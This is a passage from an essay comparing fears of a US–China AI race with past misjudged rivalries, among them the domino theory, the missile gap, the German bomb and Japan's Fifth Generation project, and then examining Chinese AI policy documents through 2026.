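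The talks also showed how officials can mistake a coincidence for a plan. In February 1965, guerrillas attacked an American compound at Pleiku, killing eight Americans, while the Soviet premier was visiting Hanoi and Johnson's national security adviser was in Saigon. Washington took the timing as a deliberate message and began bombing North Vietnam. General Dang Vu Hiep, who had been stationed nearby, told the Americans that a local commander had planned the raid long before and that nobody involved knew the adviser was in Saigon. The Soviet premier "was not pleased", because Moscow was trying to restrain Hanoi. Two days before the raid, American intelligence had concluded that he was there to join the winning side. Better information might not have changed much, though. The National Intelligence Council's volume notes that planning for a bombing campaign was already under way, and Karnow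 doubts that the truth about Pleiku would have deterred Johnson.

This testimony has limits. The Vietnamese had promised documents but supplied none, and their government had ordered them in writing not to give interviews. When the Americans asked about disagreements among Hanoi's wartime leaders, Thach said he was not allowed to publicise them. Former officials of the winning side also had a strong motive to say they had never threatened their neighbours.

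Nicholas Katzenbach, a former under secretary of state, called the domino theory wrong but not irrational, and asked how Vietnam could have convinced the United States that it was wrong. According to Shipler, the Vietnamese laughed and did not answer. The historian Robert Brigham added that in 1962 Chinese propaganda had presented the southern guerrillas' political front as the first of many, and that nothing from Hanoi suggested otherwise. The Soviet and Chinese governments had a domino theory of their own. The historian Chen Jian told the American team that Soviet and Chinese records showed a fear that losing North Korea or North Vietnam could reverse the revolution in Manchuria, and perhaps in all of China.

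Giap's answer to McNamara also deserves more weight than McNamara gave it. Hanoi wanted to rule all of Vietnam and Washington wanted to stop it. Mutual understanding would not have removed that conflict, though it might have made a compromise possible. Karnow reports that in 1962 Hanoi was ready to accept a neutral coalition in Saigon for up to 10 or 20 years, while Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought such neutralism was "tantamount to surrender". The Americans understood what Hanoi wanted in South Vietnam, but they were wrong about whose interests it served and how far beyond South Vietnam it meant to expand.

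### After Saigon fell

Communist forces took Cambodia and South Vietnam in April 1975, and Laos by the end of the year. Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines did not become communist. Lawrence writes that events matched the CIA's 1967 forecast almost exactly. NATO survived, though the communist victory encouraged a few radical governments and insurgencies elsewhere.

The idea of a single communist bloc proved even less accurate. Less than four years after the American defeat, Vietnam had fought wars with two other communist governments, Cambodia's and China's. Cambodia's new rulers, the Khmer Rouge, were allies of China and soon became enemies of Vietnam. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove them from power. China attacked Vietnam in response in February 1979 and withdrew after about a month of heavy fighting.

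Hanoi was still a danger to some of its neighbors. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for a decade and in Laos for about as long, which is hard to reconcile with Co's claim that his government had only ever wanted national liberation. Arthur Wortzel, an American who interviewed officials in five Southeast Asian countries during the war, found that the Lao and the Thai worried more than others about expansion by Hanoi, and at least in Laos the worry was justified. The Khmer Rouge also killed well over a million Cambodians, deaths that an assessment of how defeat would affect American power leaves out.

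### Two tests of the theory

The domino theory is partly a claim about how rivals judge a country that has lost a war. Many American officials thought that if the United States gave up in Vietnam, Soviet leaders would conclude that it would not fight for Europe or Japan either. The political scientist Ted Hopf tested this in *Peripheral Visions* (1994) by reading more than 500 articles and nearly 300 speeches by Soviet policymakers. He found that they did not draw that conclusion, and that after Vietnam they were more interested in the prospects for better relations with the West than in American weakness.

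Hopf had to rely mostly on Soviet leaders' public statements, and a leader who expected NATO to collapse might not have said so in public. There is more evidence for the narrower fear that defeat in Vietnam would encourage Soviet intervention elsewhere in the Third World. The Soviet Union backed revolutionary governments in Angola and Ethiopia soon after Saigon fell, and the American defeat may have made those ventures look safer. But these ventures were far from Western Europe, and officials had used the danger to Western Europe to justify fighting in places like Angola.

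The economists Peter Leeson and Andrea Dean tested the claim that regimes spread between neighbours. *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009) covers more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000 and measures how far a country's level of democracy follows that of its neighbours. They found a small effect, in which a country picks up about 11 per cent of the average change in democracy among its neighbours.

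If one of a country's four neighbours becomes a dictatorship and loses 80 points on a 100-point scale of democracy, the neighbours' average falls by 20 points and the country itself loses about two. If all of the next country's neighbours had lost two points each, it would lose about 0.2. On these figures, the last domino would barely move, though Eisenhower was certain that it would fall.

An average over 150 years can hide rare cascades, such as the one in Eastern Europe in 1989. Leeson and Dean also measured democracy, whereas Eisenhower was worried about communism, and South Vietnam was not a democracy to begin with. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that countries usually follow their neighbours, but weaker evidence about any one region during a decade of upheaval.

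### Whether the war bought time

Defenders of the war say the events of 1975 were not a fair test of the theory. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines faced armed communist movements in 1965 and were too weak to resist for long. He said that by fighting for ten years, America gave them time to build up their economies and governments, so they were much more stable when Saigon fell. Rostow, who had helped to run the war, made the same case in the 1990s. Lee had no such role to defend, although Singapore did want America to stay in Asia. Wortzel also found that none of the region's governments doubted the threat was real.

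The main difficulty is that the CIA predicted in June 1964, before the war had given these countries any extra time, that most of them would resist communism. Events in the region support that prediction. Britain and Malaya had largely defeated Malaya's communist guerrillas by 1960. Indonesia had one of the largest communist parties in the world until its army destroyed the party in 1965 and 1966, killing hundreds of thousands of people. The generals had many reasons of their own to act after a failed coup in which several of their colleagues died, though some supporters of the war think the arrival of American troops in Vietnam emboldened them.

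Lee's argument also makes the theory impossible to disprove. If Thailand had fallen to communism, that would have confirmed the theory, and since it didn't, the war is credited with saving it. Ten years of American protection and spending may still have helped some governments. But that is a much smaller benefit than saving a whole region from communism, and it has to justify the deaths of 58,000 Americans and, by McNamara's figure, 3.4 million Vietnamese. The fighting also spread into Cambodia and helped wreck the country before the Khmer Rouge took it over.

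### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dugan is right that the domino theory has a similar structure to the belief that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Each starts with a guess about what an enemy wants and adds a series of mostly untested steps leading to disaster. The New York Review of Books called the domino principle "mechanistic" because it assumes that a first event must lead to a fixed end, and so exaggerates the importance of any single loss. The belief about AI rests on a similar assumption. Such claims can also raise the stakes, as Washington's did in Vietnam, because a president who has called the race decisive will find it harder to accept second place.

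But Hanoi's intentions were easier to discover than Beijing's are now. Ho wrote to President Truman seeking support for independence and received no answer. He also told Archimedes Patti, an American intelligence officer, that he would not let another power replace the French, and Patti took him seriously. Washington could have asked more people like Patti. It could also have checked Ho's claim against Vietnamese history without trusting anyone in Hanoi. Le Loi drove out the Chinese in 1428, and a lake in Hanoi commemorates him. There is no similar record against which to check Beijing's intentions for superintelligence, because no government has ever had the chance to use or refuse it.

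AI could also spread more easily than communism did. A revolution needs a party, a grievance and usually an army, and most of Southeast Asia lacked the right combination. Rivals can steal or copy an AI model without any of these, so one country's breakthrough could quickly become another's. But easier copying weakens the case that the first country to make a breakthrough would dominate for good.

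Vietnam differs most from an AI race in the consequences of a mistake. CIA analysts pointed out in 1967 that great powers had often absorbed setbacks without permanent loss. The United States did so again after 1975, when the wider collapse predicted by the domino theory did not follow. A country that wrongly dismissed a rival's decisive strategic advantage would have no chance to recover. Vietnam is a good reason to distrust confident claims about an enemy's aims, but it does not show that a country could survive losing an AI race.

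That depends on what the extra capability could do. At the press conference where Eisenhower introduced the domino theory, a reporter asked him whether he was afraid that Russia would build bigger hydrogen bombs first. He said he wasn't, because he saw no reason to build a bomb bigger than needed and did not know "what bigger ones would do".

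## Technology programmes aimed at a misjudged rival

Governments have misjudged their rivals' technology programmes as badly as Washington misjudged Hanoi, and these mistakes more closely resemble the dispute about AI. Some states raced against a rival that had given up or barely started, while others failed to notice a rival building on an enormous scale. A hostile rival is not necessarily racing. Hitler wanted to dominate Europe, but his government never made a full attempt at the atomic bomb.

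### The German atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler quickly saw that his government might use it to build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, written largely by Leo Szilard. Their fear was reasonable because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, had started a uranium project that spring, and controlled the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, so that Hitler would not have the only bomb.

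Germany had decided against a full effort to build an atomic bomb before most Allied scientists joined the race. In June 1942, German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons, so Hitler chose to continue only small-scale reactor research, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credits the German physicists with playing down the bomb so that nobody would order them to build it. Secret recordings of captured physicists make this doubtful. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, and then badly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed.

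British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the British made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed the British conclusion.

By then the Manhattan Project had acquired other purposes. American officials had apparently passed over Germany as the first target in May 1943, according to *Always the Target*, from the research institute IEER. One reason was that German scientists could have learned more than Japanese ones from a bomb that failed to explode. The scientists building the bomb did not know that officials had discussed targets.

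Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of him, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remark over dinner in March 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock" in *Leaving the Bomb Project*. When it became clear late that year that Germany had no bomb, he no longer had a reason to work on one, and he left before Christmas. His superiors forbade him to discuss the decision with his colleagues.

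Hardly anyone else left. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason people gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. Many had also begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, but the CERN Courier notes that few asked whether they should stop.

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of America's national output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start it, given what they knew in 1942. But they argue that better intelligence about Germany's bomb programme could have freed those resources for the rest of the war effort and delayed nuclear weapons, partly because Soviet spies would have had less to steal.

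In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The Americans later underestimated the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Houghton (2014), in *Industrial Hubris*, intelligence agencies had thought 1953 the most probable date, Groves had predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman had thought it would never happen.

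### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Late that year, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. Americans feared a Soviet lead, which they called the missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how Senator John F. Kennedy used this fear in his campaign for president, preferring the Air Force's figures to the lower ones officials gave him.

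An earlier false alarm came in 1955, when American analysts forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960 because they assumed Moscow would want a fleet like America's. The bombers never appeared, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history written inside the CIA, compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

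| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Americans to overestimate his missile force. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In fact, the first Soviet intercontinental missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. It needed huge support facilities and fuel that could not be stored in it for long, so the Soviet government waited for a better model.

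Some American analysts noticed that the evidence didn't fit a large Soviet missile force. They had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and the following July, but saw only 15. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and somebody should have noticed that much activity. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence. This was possible, because spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but each empty site should have made a large force seem less likely.

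Roland Inlow, who led much of the CIA's work on the problem, reported that the agencies disagreed mainly about what Moscow wanted. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought it was seeking decisive superiority, while others thought it wanted a strong deterrent or cared more about space. Analysts had so little evidence about the missiles that they relied on their beliefs about Soviet motives, and their employers' interests probably influenced them too. All the estimates were too high, but Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, and the lowest from the Army and Navy.

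Satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate of September 1961, which gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, though the Air Force argued for about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear adviser, recalled it as giving the Soviet Union exactly four missiles against about 40 American ones, but analysts arrived at the figure of four afterwards.

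After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic weapons. It would have built intercontinental missiles anyway, since Eisenhower had given them top priority in 1955, but the alarm affected how many it built and how fast. The build-up continued after Washington learned that the missile gap was in America's favour, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The American lead may have encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the medium-range weapons he had in large numbers could reach the United States from there.

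### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo and described a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Its "Fifth Generation" machines would use many processors at once, reason by formal logic, and eventually understand speech and translate languages. Japanese companies had recently taken much of the memory-chip market from American ones, so many Americans expected them to do the same in AI. In their popular book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck called for a national response.

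The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. DARPA planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years, and had spent about $1 billion by 1993. The agency promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) traces the plan largely to Robert Kahn, a DARPA manager who thought computer research needed more money. Japan's project gave DARPA a good argument in Congress.

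The Japanese project was civilian and much smaller. Over the decade it spent more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. It was also unusually open, publishing its results and receiving foreign visitors, so Americans could easily follow its progress. Its researchers built working parallel computers and a programming language for them. But ordinary computers improved so fast that few companies wanted specialised ones, and the project fell far short of its goals for conversation and translation. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

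The American programme missed its main targets too. Its driverless vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour in good conditions, but shadows caused it to make errors. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. But the programme paid for useful work on speech recognition and parallel computing.

This mistake did little harm, since the United States and Japan were allies and neither was likely to attack the other over computers. AI researchers probably suffered most. DARPA cut their funding in the late 1980s, when they could not deliver what the agency had promised in order to beat Japan.

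### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons.

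Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States in 1992 that he and his colleagues had assumed Washington was cheating too. He changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found that the work had stopped. Washington may have caused some of this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, argued in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

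Belief in American cheating probably does not fully explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, had told the government that the country was falling behind in molecular biology, and weapons funding was a way to catch up. Once Biopreparat existed, its managers had little reason to find out that it was unnecessary. Soviet leaders may also have wanted a weapon that the United States had given up. People who worked on an illegal programme have a motive to say they thought the other side was doing the same.

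The West made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

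In the missile gap, Americans thought their rival was ahead when it was behind. Here one side had stopped and announced it, but the other apparently did not believe it. The side that had stopped also failed to see how much its rival was building. More restraint would not have corrected either mistake without some way to check what laboratories were doing.

### OpenAI and DeepMind

Companies can also develop a technology because they distrust a rival. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

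The emails became public when Musk sued OpenAI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if the company won. The following year two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded him that he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared the fear, but objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator instead.

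DeepMind was trying to build AGI, so Altman and Musk were right about its programme, but they had much less evidence about its intentions. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an ethics board as part of the sale, which suggests that they too worried about who would control AGI. OpenAI's founders then helped create a faster race. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out a chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. Former OpenAI employees had already founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

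### Overestimates and underestimates

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary just as evidence for the missile gap was collapsing, blamed arms races on mistakes like these. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but the industry to build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but prepared for the worst plausible case by building large Minuteman and submarine forces. Soviet planners, also unsure of American intentions, feared that the United States might become able to destroy their forces in a first strike, so they built more as well. McNamara concluded that by 1967 both sides had far more than they needed to deter an attack, and that the United States would have built less if it had known Soviet plans.

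McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and argued against a large missile defence because the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel its advantage (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). But in the same speech, he announced a smaller defence against China, which he thought might have its first intercontinental missiles in the early 1970s. China did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until about 1981.

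Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, thought that people had generalised far too much from the missile gap. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the US defence secretary's annual reports between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. Most forecasts gave a range. The midpoint was too high only twice, and the top of the range only nine times. On average, the midpoint was two-thirds of the true figure for intercontinental missiles and about three-quarters for submarine-launched missiles.

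Those averages understate the error because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when officials made the forecasts. Beyond those, the Soviet Union added three times as many intercontinental missiles as the midpoints of the forecasts implied.

Wohlstetter also pointed out that the missile gap was a mistake about only one kind of missile. During the same years, Americans greatly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles Moscow would aim at Europe, and by 1963 this error was about as large as the missile gap. They had assumed Soviet planners would care most about attacking America.

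His sample begins in 1962, just after the worst overestimates. The 51 forecasts are also not fully independent, since officials who wrongly expected the Soviet build-up to level off would repeat the mistake each year. But the CIA's own historians broadly agree with him. The agency's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that analysts underestimated Soviet missile launchers in the 1960s by about the same number as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, though the 1960s error was a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

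McNamara and Wohlstetter could both be right. If Americans did not see how much 1,000 Minuteman missiles would frighten Moscow, they would underestimate what it would build in response, as the theory of spirals predicts. A Soviet government that wanted superiority from the start would also have built more than Americans expected. We can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is correct.

Wohlstetter gave another reason to doubt that exaggerated fears cause races. A state that overestimates its rival may decide that competing is hopeless, as McNamara did when he argued against a large missile defence. American spending on strategic weapons also fell after 1961, although the theory of an accelerating race would have predicted growth.

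Some critics thought the CIA was too trusting of the Soviet Union. In 1976 its director, George Bush, let outside experts use the agency's secret material to write competing assessments. The best-known group, Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, reported in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans and wanted only deterrence. Team B believed Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could win a nuclear war.

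The criticism was partly fair, since analysts had assumed that Moscow would copy American priorities when they overestimated its bombers and again when they underestimated its missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises Team B for exposing this habit and says it persists. But analysts can know that a rival's priorities differ from their own without knowing what they are. According to a Los Angeles Times article (1993), Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. Team B also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet it suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one undetected, so a lack of evidence could not have reassured it.

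The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that Team B represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing new ones. Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, according to an encyclopedia entry on the team. The CIA also became more pessimistic, and an internal review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had repeatedly exaggerated the pace of Soviet modernisation.

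American analysts overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s, underestimated them in the 1960s and overestimated them again later. Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over one error encouraged the next. If he was right, an official who has just read about the missile gap might overcorrect and underestimate China.

### How common mistaken sprints are

Belfield and Ruhl call cases like the Manhattan Project and the missile gap "mistaken sprints". They don't claim that every sprint is mistaken or that every mistaken sprint is harmful, but they want experts who are about to join a race to check first whether the rival is racing, and to keep checking. AI may need more checking than missiles did, because a government could exaggerate its software without having to hide anything as large as Khrushchev's lack of missile bases. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues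 that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that others may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist.

Their advice is sensible, but a few famous errors are weak evidence of how often a feared rival is really racing. Historians write more about false alarms because they make better stories than correct judgements do. Suppose that governments had begun 100 programmes out of fear of a rival, and the rival was really racing in 80 of them. If half of the 20 mistakes became famous, but only one in 20 of the correct judgements did, there would be ten famous mistakes and four famous correct judgements. Mistakes would then make up about 71 per cent of the famous cases, though only 20 per cent of all cases.

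Some fears about a rival's weapons programme have been correct. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, Soviet physicists were already working on one, and they tested a device with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953. Before the First World War, Britain was right that Germany was building battleships to challenge its navy. Governments have also been too complacent about rivals, as when the first Soviet atomic bomb surprised the United States.

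A fair test of how often governments misjudge rivals would list every programme that a government justified by a rival's progress, then check what the rival was doing at the time. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. Past cases show that intelligent people with secret information have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated a rival's programme, but without the full list we can't use those cases to estimate how likely it is that Americans are wrong about China.

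The cases do offer more evidence about how hard it is to stop a programme. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was out of the race, and the United States kept building missiles after it knew it was ahead. By then each programme had a large workforce, political supporters and new purposes. A country that plans to race first and find out later what its rival wants may therefore struggle to change course.

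### Arms races and war

A needless race would matter much more if it made war likely. The political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few wars supplied most of his evidence. In 1983, Paul Diehl recounted the cases, combining these pairs and measuring military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that no mutual build-up preceded ten of the 13 wars. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that rival states were more likely to fight if they had been in an arms race, which partly supported Wallace's finding.

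Even a reliable correlation between arms races and wars would not show that the races cause the wars, because states that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Wohlstetter thought that nobody had convincingly explained how spending on weapons would lead to war. The risk of accidental nuclear war, for example, depends on how well a state protects and controls its weapons, so spending to improve these can lower the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear arms for four decades without fighting each other directly, but one pair of countries is far too little evidence that such races are safe.

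It is also unclear whether these studies apply to AI. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, usually above 10 per cent a year, compared with the normal 4 or 5 per cent. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applied this definition and found that military AI did not qualify. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre thinks the competition is better described as a security dilemma.

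Most scholars agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they tend to use terms such as "technology race" instead, because AI has so many civilian uses. These scholars accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say signs of such an arms race are already visible, but they are unsure whether it will make war between great powers more likely.

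The usual definition of an arms race leaves out what people who worry about superintelligence fear most, which is that a civilian laboratory could build a system that gives its country a decisive military advantage. If that were possible, a rival would have to watch the laboratory's spending as closely as the army's. Two countries could then be in a very dangerous race that Wallace's definition would not count as an arms race.

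Haste can also do harm without a war. Scharre warns that militaries might skip tests to deploy AI before their rivals, and gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the pressure did not come from competition with a foreign rival.

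## What China's government wants from AI

We can't infer from past misjudgements how likely Americans are to be wrong about China, so we have to look at what China's government writes, says, buys and permits. The government might want superintelligence to gain an advantage over others. It might not want superintelligence but fear being without it if America succeeds, as Patrick Dugan believes. Or it might be thinking mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and give superintelligence little thought.

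Each motive should lead to different behavior. A government that wanted superintelligence for advantage would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few very large sites, hide its best results, and continue even if the United States stopped. A government acting out of fear would do some of the same things, but it would increase or reduce its effort as the United States did. A government that mainly wanted useful AI would set targets for adoption and care more about price than about being first.

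| Evidence | Seeks superintelligence for advantage | Fears lacking superintelligence | Mainly wants useful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official goals | More capable models, perhaps in secret | Parity with the United States | Wider use of AI |
| Scarce chips | In a few huge sites | Enough in one place to catch up quickly | With many different users |
| Best models | Secret | Secret once they matter militarily | On sale or free to download |
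| Response if America stopped | Carry on | Stop too, if it trusted the halt | Carry on with applications |

Governments have mixed motives, and those motives are especially hard to tell apart with AGI because it would also be extremely useful in factories. Beijing could want AGI for the same reason it wants robots. A Chinese document that mentions AGI therefore doesn't show that anyone in Beijing wants superintelligence, let alone wants to dominate with it.

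### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its aim was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*. Its research goals included mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence".

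The state's AI "megaproject" had only about $300 million, which ended up funding dozens of small research projects, according to a 2025 ChinaTalk debate between an imaginary believer in a Chinese race to AGI and an imaginary sceptic. Most of the money for AI went elsewhere, and Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. Singer and Sheehan (2025) add in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders then understood AI through uses like these and did not yet see what generative models could do.

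The Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders, first used the Chinese term for AGI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". About two months later, an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, defined it as AI that can do several kinds of task, the opposite of specialised AI. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The ministry described projects requiring data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were planning sites with 100,000.

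Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in his newsletter High Capacity that the few official texts to use the Chinese term for AGI seem to mean general-purpose AI. Hannas and Chang, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, think that outsiders widely misunderstand the term, and they put it first on their list of myths about China's pursuit of AGI. The English phrase "artificial general intelligence" is hardly more precise, since nothing in it requires a machine to outdo people at everything. The Chinese term alone doesn't establish that a text means either a modest tool or a superhuman mind.

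In August 2025 the State Council published its plan for "AI Plus", a campaign to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and foreign cooperation. Officials want AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers the plan one of the most important documents in Chinese AI policy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses fairly little on the most advanced models.

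The analyst Julian Gewirtz has asked whether the public focus on applications might be a smoke screen for pursuing AGI. Sheehan can't rule this out, but he explains that the government's public plans signal its priorities to every official, who can expect better evaluations and faster promotion for acting on them. Companies and universities follow. If the Party's leaders secretly cared most about AGI, they would be sending much of their scarce money, chips and talent in the wrong direction to keep up the pretense.

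The Five-Year Plan for 2026–30, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first important national policy document to do so. In Euclera's English version, *15th Five Year Plan*, planners promise to encourage AI agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates the same words as exploring development paths "for" general AI. "Towards" implies that the technology doesn't exist yet, which would fit AGI, but "for" could also describe work on the chatbots China already has.

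The planners wrote slightly more about general intelligence than the post's author says. The author complains that they gave less than half a sentence in 140 pages to what the author considers the most important invention in history. In a passage on brain science, the planners also promise to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", at the end of a sentence that is otherwise largely about treating brain disease.

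The plan's most urgent language concerns chips. Planners want "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on that list. The translated text commits the government only to feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that a race to AGI would need, although CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs* reported a promise to build them.

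Observers disagreed about the plan's tone. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin Global, called it "remarkably subdued" on AI. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), said that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mostly wanted not to be too far behind the United States. Many researchers thought the tone of this plan was more confident.

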